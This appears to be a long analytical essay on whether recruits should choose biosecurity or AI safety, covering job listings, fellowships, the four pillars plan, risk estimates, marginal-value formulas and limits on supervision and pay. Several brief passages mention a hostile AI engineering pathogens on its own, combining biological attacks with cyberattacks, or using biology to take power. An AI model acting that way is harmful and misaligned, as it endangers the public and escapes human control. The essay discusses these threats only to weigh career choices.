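One exception is the fellowship on AI and biology run by ERA, a research fellowship organisation in Cambridge, which was open to any adult. *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* lists a stipend of £5,250 and free accommodation, and describes the programme as especially valuable for doctoral students, professionals from neighbouring fields and early-career researchers, among others. The fellowship lasts eight weeks, so it belongs to the part of the path that the essayist already thought was well supplied.

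The Scoville Peace Fellowship accepts applicants with a bachelor's degree and treats graduate study as a plus, according to its *Application Information*. Its *Meet our Fellows* lists a spring 2026 fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), but the placement may not have involved biology, because NTI also works on nuclear weapons. For an ordinary job on its biology team, NTI's *Program Associate/Program Officer, Global Biological Policy and Programs* requires a master's degree and lists a salary of $66,000 to $100,000.

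### What the 2025 job listings show

A member of the 80,000 Hours job-board team replied to the essay with data on the 287 biosecurity roles the board had posted in 2025, tagged by the experience they called for.

| Experience tag | Listings |
|---|---|
| Entry-level | 32 |
| Entry-level and junior (1–4 years) | 12 |
| Junior (1–4 years) | 69 |
| Junior and mid-level (1–9 years) | 31 |
| Mid-level (5–9 years) | 73 |
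| Mid-level and senior | 20 |
| Senior (10 or more years) | 40 |
| Several levels | 10 |

The first four rows include 144 listings, about half of the total, that were open to people with under five years' experience. Just 40 were only for senior candidates. The job-board team member agreed that junior people don't have many opportunities, but thought the figures were evidence against the idea that employers favour experienced candidates.

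The figures rule out the most pessimistic reading of the essay, that nearly every advertised post is for very experienced people, but they show few openings for new graduates. The 44 listings tagged as entry-level make up about 15% of the total, or fewer than four a month. In another 31, a junior applicant would compete with people who had up to nine years' experience.

The essayist answered that many of the entry-level and junior listings were part-time projects, trial opportunities or forms for expressing interest. Others were full-time posts that also accepted senior candidates or required a master's or PhD. The essayist guessed that a young person without a PhD would struggle to find more than five or ten suitable posts on the board at any one time. Years of experience are a poor guide to the degree required, since a postdoctoral job requires a doctorate but may not require previous employment.

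Both sides admitted gaps in their evidence. The job board misses some vacancies, and its staff choose what to post according to their own values. The essayist relied on a job search in the United States and other Western countries, and on friends' experiences. There is also no comparable count of AI safety listings. If half of biosecurity listings are open to people with under five years' experience, we would need to know whether the AI safety figure is 40% or 80% before calling biosecurity unusually closed.

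A smaller sample looks more like the market the essayist described. *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (Tessa and Anemone, 2025) listed a vice-presidency at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford, a lead research post at OpenAI and several specialist roles at SecureBio. It also listed grantmaking jobs at Open Philanthropy that required no biology background. The only job it described as junior was a software engineering post that SecureBio's AI team planned to advertise soon. This was one issue of a newsletter read mostly by people already in the field.

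### Minimum requirements and actual hires

Another reader of the essay pointed out that the people hired may have far more experience than a listing requires. Suppose 100 people apply for a post that requires at least one year's experience, and 20 of them have six or more. The employer can be sincere about the minimum and still choose one of the 20. The more applicants there are, the less a beginner can infer about their chances from the minimum.

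The leader of SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for signs of new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs, replied to the essay by pointing to a relatively junior vacancy. He conceded that SecureBio had hired mostly senior people, but said that this job needed neither another degree nor five to ten years of preparation. SecureBio's *Bioinformatics Engineer* supports his claim. It requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience, two years of professional work, and expertise in at least three of nine technical areas. Candidates can be strong in either software or bioinformatics if they are willing to learn the other.

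The preferred candidate in the same listing has a master's degree or equivalent experience and at least four years in industry. Even the minimum requirements put some capable people off. A computer science student at Yale, who was a few weeks from graduating and had worked for a year at Palantir and Amazon, told the team that they didn't think they were experienced enough to apply.

Fellowships also show a gap between who is eligible and who is selected. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security chose 25 people from more than 270 applicants for the 2026 class of Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity. *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2025) lists their employers. About ten worked for governments or international public bodies, such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the World Health Organization. Around eight more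 already worked at organisations that specialise in biosecurity or catastrophic risk, such as SecureBio. The list doesn't give the fellows' ages or degrees, but few of them look like beginners.

Hiring data would settle much of this. For each post filled in a given year, employers in both fields could report the number of applicants, the advertised minimum requirements, and the successful candidate's highest degree and years of relevant work. AI safety employers would need to report research, policy and operations jobs separately. Biosecurity is small enough for a simpler survey, which would ask everyone in Bakerlee's count what qualifications they had when they got their first job in the field. That survey would miss people who tried to enter the field and failed, so it could show that beginners sometimes succeed but not how often.

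### Whether better recruiting would close the gap

Another reply accepted that the gap exists and blamed it on poor field-building, the work of increasing the number and ability of people working on a problem. Its author, who claimed no expertise in biosecurity, thought biosecurity had historically recruited badly and had begun to improve only a few months earlier, with programmes such as ERA's. The author credited AI safety's success over the previous four years mostly to the hard work of a group of good organisers, and did not think ChatGPT's fame had made it inevitable.

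If so, much of the difference between the two fields could be temporary. AI safety has a route for beginners because people raised money for fellowships, found mentors and started student groups, and people in biosecurity could do the same. Informal routes already show a few signs of working. ALLFED, a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, said that four of its former volunteers had moved into paid biosecurity work, though volunteering only suits people who can afford to work unpaid.

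The same reply nevertheless partly agreed with the essayist. Its author noted that many people who want to enter biosecurity are already doing PhDs, thought this sensible, and suggested spending resources on doctoral students, postdocs and other experienced people, whom recruiters had barely drawn on. This approach to improving recruitment differs from AI safety's. The author also believed that most readers of the forum could quickly contribute usefully with the skills they had, and that a lack of motivation, strategy and grit would hold them back more than a lack of credentials.

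The essayist agreed that AI safety had recruited well and wondered how much of its method would transfer. New programmes could show how much. If poor recruiting is the main cause, employers will probably start hiring people from these programmes who have no further degree. If the work itself is the cause, those people will mostly go to graduate school or move to another field. For now, the case for separate markets is fairly strong for laboratory science and government, and weak for software, logistics and operations.

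### Barriers outside the richest countries

Researchers in poorer countries face obstacles that another degree won't remove. One reader of the essay described biosecurity policy as tightly regulated, dependent on relationships and hard to enter without access to elite networks. The reader thought this shut out capable researchers with both technical expertise and local knowledge.

Several of the routes above are closed to some applicants because of their nationality. Horizon fellows must be eligible to work in the United States, and the National Academies fellowship is only for US citizens. SecureBio did not offer visa sponsorship for its engineering job. The biodefense bootcamp gives priority to citizens of NATO members and of four partner countries in the Indo-Pacific. Emerging Leaders is more open, since it excludes only applicants from countries under US embargo or sanctions, and its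 2026 class included a fellow from Pakistan's National University of Medical Sciences.

Programmes designed for these researchers are small, and some expect a lot of experience. The Brown Pandemic Center's *Fellowship Announcement* offers African professionals $30,000 for a year from September 2026. It describes them as early- to mid-career but requires at least five years' experience after graduate study. A United Nations fellowship advertised by Opportunities for Africans had 20 places in 2026 for scientists under 35 from the Global South. It consists of online seminars followed by a visit to Geneva during talks on the Biological Weapons Convention. The fellowship has trained more than 140 people since 2019, but fellows still have to find a job afterwards, often in a country with no organisation devoted to worst-case biosecurity.

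## The dispute over which field should get the next recruit

Some recruits could work in either field, and most of the people who want them to choose biosecurity accept that AI is the greater danger. They argue that the next recruit may achieve more in biosecurity, a tiny field with obvious gaps, than in AI safety, a larger one where other people have already taken many of the best opportunities.

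Early in 2026 Abbey gave an informal update, *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding*, from the Coefficient Giving team that funds efforts to bring people into such fields. The team now thought biosecurity was likely neglected relative to AI safety "on the margin", meaning that one more person or programme would probably do more good in biosecurity. Abbey expected AI progress to make it much easier for a malicious person, or an AI acting on its own, to engineer dangerous pathogens, and wanted more people working on defences.

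Abbey gave no calculation, and was advising organisations that train people, not job-seekers. Abbey thought biosecurity programmes would especially suit organisations looking for a niche, and those in places with many biologists and physical engineers or with political influence over biosecurity. Berlin and Brussels seemed promising, and Boston and Washington already had active biosecurity communities. There is less reason to change an AI safety course in a city with many software engineers.

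Ajeya Cotra and Tyler John had already given reasons for individuals to choose biosecurity over AI. Cotra thought biosecurity had plenty of fairly straightforward work that could greatly reduce the risk, and that such work was much harder to find in AI, especially outside technical safety. John, in *AIxBio looks pretty bad*, suspected that too many people had gone into AI because it was new, prestigious and good for their careers. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Snyder-Beattie similarly compared the rush towards the most important problem to "five-year-olds herding to a soccer ball".

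These opinions are not fully independent. Abbey relies on research by Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity team. Cotra, who was his colleague, wrote that biosecurity was "definitely not my lane" and took her estimate of biological risk largely from him. John's sources also worked in biosecurity. Snyder-Beattie himself answered "Possibly" when Wiblin asked whether he might be a little biased towards his own area.

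### The four pillars

The new recruits would mostly work on a plan that Snyder-Beattie's team calls the four pillars: protective equipment, building protection, early detection and rapid medical countermeasures. *The four pillars*, the written version of the plan, starts from the problem that governments usually prepare by listing known pathogens and developing a medicine for each, but nobody can be sure the list is complete. Every pathogen must enter a body before it can do harm, so a good enough barrier should work even against one that nobody foresaw.

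The first three pillars are meant to keep people alive and essential services running while scientists develop a cure. The research organisation RAND studied three scenarios that show why one defence may not be enough. In the first, a lethal disease spreads too fast for medicine to keep up, so workers need masks. In the second, it infects much of the population before anyone has visible symptoms, so early detection matters most. In the third, it persists in the environment, and people also need clean buildings where they can take their masks off.

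The targets and costs below come from *The four pillars*, and the staffing needs from Snyder-Beattie's interview.

| Pillar | Target for the end of 2027 | Estimated cost | People wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | 30 million respirators for critical workers in the United States | Under $500 million | Experts in manufacturing, product design, logistics and global health |
| Building protection | A tested guide that lets ordinary people convert a building within two weeks | $5–10 million a year | Hands-on engineers and project managers |
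| Early detection | Recognition of any new pathogen at least a month before most people would have caught it | Under $100 million a year | Data and laboratory scientists, logistics and government affairs staff |
| Medical countermeasures | None given | None given | Biomedical researchers |

The first two pillars use things that already exist, so they call for manufacturing and logistics. The mask that Snyder-Beattie showed Wiblin is moulded as a single piece of silicone, so it needs no assembly. Wiblin remembered paying about $50 for his. Snyder-Beattie was reasonably confident that food-grade silicone, a simpler design and much larger production runs could cut the cost to $10.

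Protecting buildings raises similar problems. American industry already makes large amounts of triethylene glycol, a vapour that can disinfect air. Snyder-Beattie thought there was enough to treat all the country's industrial floor space, but in August 2025 nobody was working full time on how to distribute it in an emergency. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, a policy paper, likewise says that America will need "manufacturing and logistical muscle" as well as scientific skill.

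About half of Snyder-Beattie's team had biology backgrounds, and he had studied economics. One person on the mask project had trained as a mechanical engineer, gone into AI safety and briefly run METR, and so has already made the move that Cotra recommends. The last two pillars need more specialists. Snyder-Beattie agreed that work on medical countermeasures would benefit from subject expertise, and did not expect the most ambitious version to be ready within two and a half years.

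Wiblin said the team thought the plan could cut the worst biological risks by at least half. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* puts the possible reduction at almost 95% but gives no source. Both figures depend on the defences working, and Snyder-Beattie admitted that much of the plan had only worked on paper. He had not yet worn the mask for a full working week. He thought the vapour might cut airborne pathogens by a factor of about 30 in a room with ordinary ventilation, compared with 10,000 in still air. The plan could also fail if a biological attack coincided with a nuclear war, or if an AI combined a biological attack with cyberattacks.

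One reader of Abbey's post thought the plan needed a fifth pillar, strategy. The reader argued that a country's choice between slowing a disease and trying to eliminate it may matter more than anything else, especially for islands. The reader cited five places, including New Zealand and Taiwan, that tried to keep COVID-19 out or eliminate it and had fewer deaths than expected over the first two years. If the reader is right, biosecurity needs to recruit policy analysts who can prepare that decision, in addition to engineers.

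### The case for staying with AI

The 80,000 Hours guide *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* calls pandemics "somewhat less pressing" than AI, though probably not by a huge margin. 80,000 Hours thinks AI is more likely to cause an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. It also thinks AI safety is more neglected, because public health and biosecurity are larger and better-established professions.

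The two sides therefore disagree about which field is more neglected. Snyder-Beattie counts the few people who work on worst-case biology, while 80,000 Hours gives more weight to the profession around them. Which count is more useful depends on the job. Thousands of biomedical researchers already do work that might produce faster vaccines and antivirals, so a recruit there joins a crowded field. But hardly anyone in that profession is working out how to turn a bedroom into a clean room. Snyder-Beattie's narrow count is more useful for the first two pillars, which also most need generalists.

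A large profession also has advantages. According to the guide, the established sciences of disease and medicine make biological risk relatively tractable (extra work is likely to reduce it), while AI safety researchers still disagree about basic approaches. In an older report, *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, 80,000 Hours rated the problem only "moderately tractable" and expected no easy "silver bullets".

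The forecaster Eli Lifland raised a different objection in reply to Cotra. He said that comparing extinction risks leaves out other ways AI could shape the future, such as a small group using it to seize power. As a rule of thumb, he suggested working on whatever will most determine the future once someone develops it, especially if that may happen soon. Cotra answered that anyone who cared about those outcomes and was well suited to work on them had a stronger reason than most to stay in AI. But she thought that most generalists in AI safety were working on AI takeover or ordinary misuse, and that the comparison with biology was fair for them.

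80,000 Hours' ranking of the most pressing problems can't settle a close call between the two fields. In April 2025 the organisation decided to focus on helping the world through the arrival of human-level AI, and it no longer actively investigates unrelated problems. It says it is pretty sure that the exact order of its list is wrong in some ways. It still places catastrophic pandemics near the top, and it advises people to spread out as a problem becomes crowded. 80,000 Hours and Cotra could both be right, since AI can be the more important problem while the next mechanical engineer does more good in biosecurity.

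### Doubts about extreme biological risk

Snyder-Beattie put the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1% to 3%. The 80,000 Hours guide cites the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked specialists and experienced forecasters about dangers up to 2100. Their median estimates of the chance that a biological catastrophe would cause human extinction ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100, and the forecasters tended to give the lower figures. For a biological catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 1% to 3%.

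According to the guide, these are the best figures available, but hardly anyone has shown skill at forecasting decades ahead. The organisers chose specialists who already worked on catastrophic risks, and such people may rate those risks higher than their colleagues do.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks writers on existential risk have overstated the danger. Part 13 of his essay series *Exaggerating the risks* (Thorstad 2023) is about the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* puts the risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over a century. Ord argues that as biotechnology becomes easier to use, more of the very few people who want a worldwide catastrophe will be able to attempt one.

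Thorstad also replied to Cotra's proposal. He wrote that there was little evidence of existential risk from biology, that he had great difficulty getting anyone to tell him what they feared, and that the answers he did get were implausible. Snyder-Beattie offered mirror bacteria as a concrete example, which addresses the complaint that nobody will name a danger but doesn't show how likely the danger is. In the interview, Snyder-Beattie had put the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria at perhaps 0.25%, down from 1–2% before scientists began to turn against making them.

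A sceptic of extreme biological risk can still support some biosecurity work, because masks and early detection would also help in an ordinary pandemic. Tyler John says that few of the people he talks to now care only about extinction, though he concedes that the extinction case is more convincing for AI than for biology. If Thorstad is right, a generalist who cares mainly about extinction has little reason to leave AI for biology unless they also come to doubt the risk from AI.

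### A worked example

A simple formula shows how much these disagreements matter. Suppose that the value of one more recruit is proportional to

risk × tractability ÷ headcount.

Risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, and tractability is the share of that risk the field would remove if it grew by, say, 10%. Dividing by headcount assumes diminishing returns, so the tenth person adds ten times as much as the hundredth.

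If the risk from AI is 30% and the risk from biology is 2%, the middle of Snyder-Beattie's range, then the risk from AI is 15 times as large. McAleese estimates that 1,100 people work on AI safety, and *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk* gives a figure of 160 for biology, so AI safety has about 6.9 times as many people. On these figures, biology must be about 2.2 times as tractable as AI (15 divided by 6.9) for the next recruit to do as much good there as in AI.

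The table repeats the calculation with other estimates of risk. Each figure shows how tractable biology must be, as a multiple of AI's tractability, for the two to break even. Where the figure is below 1, biology comes out ahead even if the two are equally tractable.

| Biological risk | If AI risk is 30% | If AI risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 3% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

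Snyder-Beattie used the 30% figure to show that even someone so worried about AI might reasonably choose biology; it was not his own estimate. Cotra's range for AI was 20% to 30%, and at 20% for AI and 3% for biology the two fields come out almost level. Ord's estimates, 1 in 10 for AI and about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, are close to the bottom right of the table. At the tournament's lowest median for biology, 1 in 50,000, and with AI risk still at 30%, biology would have to be about 2,200 times as tractable as AI for the fields to come out level. But someone who accepts the sceptical forecasters' view of biology should check those forecasters' estimates for AI before keeping the 30%.

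The headcounts are a bigger problem because they aren't comparable. 80,000 Hours says on its problem list that fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing risks from AI, and in *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* that probably around 1,000 work on AI alignment and control. With 10,000 people in AI, the break-even figure falls from 2.2 to about 0.24. If ordinary pandemic work is instead given enough weight to raise the biosecurity total to 1,600, the figure rises to about 22. Changing who counts can therefore reverse the answer even if the risk estimates stay the same.

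Nobody has measured tractability. Cotra and Snyder-Beattie could easily be right that biology is more than twice as tractable, since its projects have clear targets and budgets. But a clear target may be impossible to reach, and a finished stockpile reduces risk only if people use it properly in an emergency.

The formula also treats each danger as if the other didn't exist. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such calculations often ignore background risk, the risk from other dangers that remains after one is reduced. Surviving a pandemic does less for the long-term future if AI may destroy humanity anyway. If the two risks are independent, a 30% risk from AI lowers the long-term value of biosecurity work by 30%, while a 2% biological risk lowers the value of AI work by only 2%. The break-even figure then rises from 2.2 to about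 3.

However, the risks aren't really independent. Cotra guessed that Snyder-Beattie's estimate of 1% to 3% included people using AI to cause a biological catastrophe but excluded an AI using biology to take power. Defences against pathogens might help in both cases, so she thought her comparison was somewhat unfair to biology.

Averages across a field are also a poor guide to the value of particular jobs. Nobody was working full time on distributing disinfectant vapour, so the formula would give the first person to do so infinite value. But that person might achieve nothing without an engineer to test the equipment and an official willing to read the results, so the fifth recruit to a very small field can be worth more than the first.

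The better field for the next recruit also depends on how many people have already moved. Suppose biosecurity is three times as tractable as AI safety, AI risk is 30% and biological risk is 2%. After about 50 people had moved from AI safety to biosecurity, the next person would do as much good in either field. Those 50 people are under 5% of AI safety's staff by McAleese's count, but they would enlarge the worst-case biosecurity workforce by almost a third. Tyler John's appeal is for three to five people, far fewer than 50.

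### What AI progress changes

Funders now give AI progress as one of their main reasons for hiring in biosecurity. When Coefficient Giving invited biosecurity proposals in spring 2026, it warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to develop. In January 2026 Wiblin interviewed Richard Moulange, who worked on AI and biology at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic during 2026 at 1% to 2% and expected the annual risk to rise. His estimate isn't comparable with Snyder-Beattie's figure, because a pandemic can be terrible without threatening human survival.

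Moulange pointed out that AI models had outscored specialists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Anthropic's studies also suggested that newer models helped trained biologists more than older models had. But most studies of beginners had found little evidence that the models helped them meaningfully. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* acknowledges that specialised biological models may add little to catastrophic risk if practical skill and access to equipment remain serious barriers. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* concludes that well-informed people still disagree, partly because nobody has yet carried out an AI-assisted biological attack.

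Faster AI progress leaves less time to make AI safe, so even a clear increase in biological risk would not by itself favour biosecurity. The balance would shift towards biosecurity only if biological risk grew by a larger proportion than the risk from AI, or if biosecurity had more useful work that could be finished in time. Cotra said that Snyder-Beattie's estimate of 1% to 3% already assumed that superintelligent AI might arrive fairly soon. Raising that estimate to account for AI progress would therefore partly count the same danger twice.

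The stronger argument is about timing. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that faster science brings the dangerous period forward and gives policymakers less time to respond. Snyder-Beattie adds that an attacker may need mostly information, which AI can produce quickly, while defenders need masks and filters, which factories take time to make. A country that waits until AI has clearly increased the danger may not have time to build a stockpile.

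Some people in AI safety draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that a friendly advanced AI will find better defences than anyone can plan today, and that masks won't save anyone from a hostile one. Snyder-Beattie thinks this ignores the cases in between. A hostile AI might be dangerous without being all-powerful, or a person might misuse a system that has no aims of its own. Even a friendly superintelligence would have to get the masks made. His reply is convincing if those middle cases are reasonably likely, but weaker for someone who expects AI to become overwhelmingly powerful almost at once.

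The deadline in *The four pillars* also affects who should switch. Someone who joins at the start of 2027 and spends six months learning the subject has only six months left before the deadline. A supply manager who can start negotiating with mask makers in the first week would help the plan much more than an equally able person who needs a year's training.

### Why personal fit can outweigh the calculation

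80,000 Hours says that a person may well have 100 times the impact in an opportunity that suits them better. It doesn't explain the number, but a much smaller difference would be enough to decide which field someone should choose. In the first example, a machine-learning researcher who would be five times as effective in AI safety should stay there even if biology were ten times as tractable, while a mechanical engineer who would be three times as effective on masks should choose biology even if the two fields were equally tractable.

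Cotra took fit into account in her proposal. She thought switching should appeal most to people with a background in engineering or the hard sciences, and to those who want technical problems with quick feedback but aren't suited to machine-learning research. She also had in mind people who struggle to tell whether their work in AI does any good. An experienced AI lobbyist who enjoys politics fits none of these descriptions, and their contacts would be of little use in manufacturing masks.

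Fit also depends on whether anyone else would do the job. Snyder-Beattie said that people he urged to take a role often assumed someone else would fill it, when he could think of only one person who could. If he is right about a particular vacancy, the lack of other candidates matters more than either field's average. A candidate should still ask who else has applied and what will happen to the project if they say no.

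Most undecided people don't yet know where they would do best. 80,000 Hours advises them to list their options, work out what they are most unsure about, and test it on a small scale. Someone choosing between these two fields could spend a few weekends getting price quotes from mask suppliers and a few more helping to run an AI safety course.

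## Whether the shortage is of recruits or of places for them

Capable recruits need employers with the time and money to take them on. Absorption capacity is the number of newcomers a field can employ and supervise well in a given period. When it is low, employers can complain of a shortage while turning away people who could do the work, and further recruiting mostly adds to the number of people waiting for a place.

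Something similar seems to be happening in AI safety. A set of 25 interviews from 2026 included 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with people who lead organisations or match candidates to jobs. One organisation had received 670 applications for a special projects post. A hiring manager said at least 20 candidates in each round looked immediately qualified. Yet posts stayed empty for months, and some interviewees had met employers who said they would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person. One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

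### Why an employer might leave a post empty

This caution can be rational. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good hire adds 1 unit of value to a small organisation and a bad hire removes 2, because a senior colleague has to correct the work and eventually handle a dismissal. Hiring is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above two-thirds. An employer with 20 applicants who each have a 60% chance of succeeding would reject them all, although about 12 of them would have done well.

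But the calculation assumes that nothing is lost while a post is empty. If the vacancy itself means a loss of half a unit, the threshold falls to 50%, and the employer should hire one of the 20. The 2026 interviewers argued that if there is little time to make AI safe, every month a post stays empty is a loss. Some of the professionals they spoke to also contrasted the cautious hiring with the field's readiness to take risks elsewhere, for example in grantmaking. Employers could reply that a bad hire does more harm than outsiders imagine, but neither side has published figures.

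The employer also wants to know which 12 would do well, and tests help only a little. MATS, a ten-week AI safety research fellowship in Berkeley, gave some of its summer 2026 applicants an exercise in judging a research idea. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the scores of 393 applicants with the mentors' choices. When an applicant whom a mentor ranked was paired at random with one whom no mentor ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A broader score for research, technical and social skills did about as well. These figures measure agreement with mentors, not later performance, but they help explain why employers want to hear from someone who has worked with the candidate.

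### What AI safety employers say

John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in the last quarter of 2025. MATS picked the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and the interviews were mostly about technical research, with fewer about governance. Teichman calls the result a synthesis of impressions, so it has no percentages.

His interviewees described a field with many talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. Even when an organisation has money, each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality suffers. Organisations therefore look for people who can work alone from the start. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they know. They give little weight to ordinary academic references because "every professor says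 their students are brilliant".

These employers value fellowships partly because a mentor can watch someone work for weeks. Some thought even three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

Some larger organisations clearly had room to grow, but internal headcount rules, rather than limits on supervision, stopped them from doing so. AI companies also use their own engineers to fill many of the jobs that turn safety research into working products, so outside fellows struggle to get those jobs.

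In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, which covers technical research, policy and communications, hiring managers had most difficulty finding people who can "own and lead work independently" and who care deeply about AI risk. BlueDot turned their answers into sample profiles, mostly for leads. The sample research lead is a recognised expert with publications, and the sample policy lead has worked directly with government. Candidates don't need years in AI safety itself, and a few impressive projects can substitute for a long career.

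Benjamin Todd and a colleague got more encouraging answers in 2025 from 38 people who run AI safety organisations. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, several of them say that outside technical AI research, a talented person, or one with one to three years of relevant experience, may need only a BlueDot course or a fellowship before being hired. One to three years of general policy experience also seemed to be plenty for AI policy. Employers had most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI.

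The 80,000 Hours summary gives no count of answers and doesn't mention supervision. The closest it comes to MATS's point about references is advising candidates to publish work and meet people at events, so that employers can see they are reliable. BlueDot doesn't discuss references either. MATS is therefore the only source for the claim that trusted colleagues' opinions dominate hiring, though the claim fits the 2026 interviewees' complaints.

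These findings conflict less than they seem to, because 80,000 Hours' encouraging advice excludes technical research, the area where MATS found supervisors scarcest. Someone who has spent three years in a legislator's office may be formally junior but need little supervision in a policy job.

Vacancies point towards the stricter account. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected 69 open roles on 17 June from eight AI safety organisations that publish machine-readable listings, excluding the leading AI companies. Senior titles made up 46% of the roles. Only 6%, about four jobs, were open to beginners, meaning the title included a word such as "junior" or the description asked for no more than two years' experience. The equivalent share of the 2025 biosecurity listings on the 80,000 Hours board was about 15%. One day's vacancies at eight employers are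 weak evidence for a comparison, but they don't suggest that AI safety employers are more willing than biosecurity employers to hire beginners.

MATS and BlueDot both train people for these employers, and 80,000 Hours sends people to them. MATS has some reason to stress the value of fellowships, but less reason to say that its typical graduates are hard to place, which makes its central finding more credible. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) reviewed about three years of published material and reached a similar conclusion, but it draws heavily on MATS and cites BlueDot, so it adds little independent support. It also reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. This suggests that the organisers, at least, think good applicants are scarce, though they may instead be as cautious as the employers.

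### A worked example

For jobs that need supervision, a simple formula gives the number of newcomers a field can take each year:

supervisors × trainees per supervisor ÷ years of training.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a field has 100 supervisors who can each look after two trainees, and that a trainee needs two years before working alone. Half of the field's 200 training posts become free each year, so it can take 100 new people a year. If fellowships produce 400 graduates a year, 300 of them go without a place.

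| Change | Places a year | Graduates without a place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 300 |
| A new fellowship with 100 graduates | 100 | 400 |
| 25 more supervisors | 125 | 275 |
| Three trainees per supervisor | 150 | 250 |
| One year of training instead of two | 200 | 200 |

The new fellowship may give employers better people to choose from, but it doesn't help them hire more people. A fellowship that trained supervisors would, and so would research managers, who can keep projects on course without having to be great researchers themselves. Zurek reports that research managers are particularly hard to find.

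The field can also add places by turning its own trainees into supervisors. If a fifth of the trainees who finish each year become supervisors, and no supervisor leaves, the field needs about eight years to reach 400 places a year. That is too slow for people who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years, so they would rather recruit experienced outsiders than wait for their own juniors.

No one has measured the real inputs to the formula, but fellowships show how quickly training can outgrow employment. The summer 2026 round of MATS took about 120 fellows from roughly 2,200 applicants, with about 100 mentors. Mentoring a fellow is a much smaller commitment than employing one. On MATS's biosecurity track, mentors typically offer a weekly meeting of 30 to 60 minutes, which comes to five to ten hours over ten weeks, plus messages and written comments. A junior employee needs a supervisor's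 attention for far longer, so a researcher who takes a fellow every summer may not have time to supervise a new member of staff.

The research fellowships that Topaz and colleagues counted were expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, more than three times the technical workforce in McAleese's 2025 count. The number looking for a first job was smaller, because some people complete several fellowships and others return to a degree or a job they already had. But the field would have to grow extraordinarily fast to employ most of the rest, and the formula suggests that it can't grow that fast by hiring people who need two years of help.

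### What is known about biosecurity

No one seems to have published a comparable survey of employers in worst-case biosecurity. The evidence consists of remarks by organisers and a few cases.

*If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* (July 2026) makes the most direct claim, that research programmes are short of mentors above all. It also suggests that this shortage may be fairly easy to reduce, because 20 to 30 minutes of a mentor's time each week could decide whether someone changes career, and many mentors hadn't considered the role until asked. One reader who already worked in biosecurity policy replied that most of their impact might now come from helping other people do good work, and that they had started to take more introductory calls. If many specialists feel the same way, organisers can find more mentors by asking, but they would still have to find employers for the graduates.

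The organisers of a 2026 biodefence fellowship thought that fewer than 30 people might be working on the defences in the four pillars plan. They planned a cohort of at least 20, but weren't sure whether there would be enough mentors for later cohorts of that size.

*Things we often tell people considering pivoting into biosecurity work*, an older set of notes by people in the field, lists a "shortage of organizations that can absorb talent", sparse mentoring and little growth as problems, and calls for more founders. It is an outline with no supporting data, but it raises the possibility, which the formula misses, that a good founder takes no existing place and creates several. The owners Bakerlee wants for his ten projects would be recruits of this kind. Someone who starts a respirator project and hires four engineers shortens the queue for jobs that ten more junior analysts would join.

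Training organisations describe the problem differently. BlueDot Impact wrote in a job advertisement that a lack of trained people, clear career paths and working talent pipelines holds back most biosecurity work. BlueDot was hiring someone to build those pipelines, so it was unlikely to say that the field had enough recruits.

Sometimes a post lacks only a salary, because someone already working in biosecurity can fill it. Grace Braithwaite and a colleague founded the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub in November 2023 and ran a reading group, a speaker series and a conference for about 100 people. By late 2025 they had more possible projects than they had time or money for. Coefficient Giving agreed that the hub needed a full-time employee, and Braithwaite started in November 2025.

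An engineering student who looked for biosecurity jobs on LinkedIn reported that every listing had at least 300 applicants per position. That figure includes people with no relevant skills, and LinkedIn is a poor place to look for jobs at tiny nonprofits. Still, it is hard to reconcile with a general shortage of people who want the work. This thin evidence suggests that biosecurity, like AI safety, has plenty of interested beginners and too few people who can employ them, but that it depends more on founders because it has fewer organisations to join.

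### Pay

When employers make offers and candidates refuse them, that is a sign of low pay rather than a lack of supervisors. BlueDot found some sign of a pay problem. The organisations it describes have fewer than 50 staff and can't match big technology companies' salaries, so they look for people with motives other than money. That rules out some experienced engineers, who are also the people best able to supervise others. A pay gap can therefore lead to a shortage of supervisors.

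METR advertises salaries of up to $503,000 and still has a shortage, and biosecurity posts pay much less. SecureBio's *NAO Head of Biosecurity Response*, a senior job that closed to applications in October 2025, offered roughly $130,000 to $170,000, with possible exceptions for outstanding candidates. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's biology post, for more junior staff with a master's degree, started at $66,000. An engineer who could earn METR's top salary would take a pay cut of about two-thirds or more in the SecureBio job.

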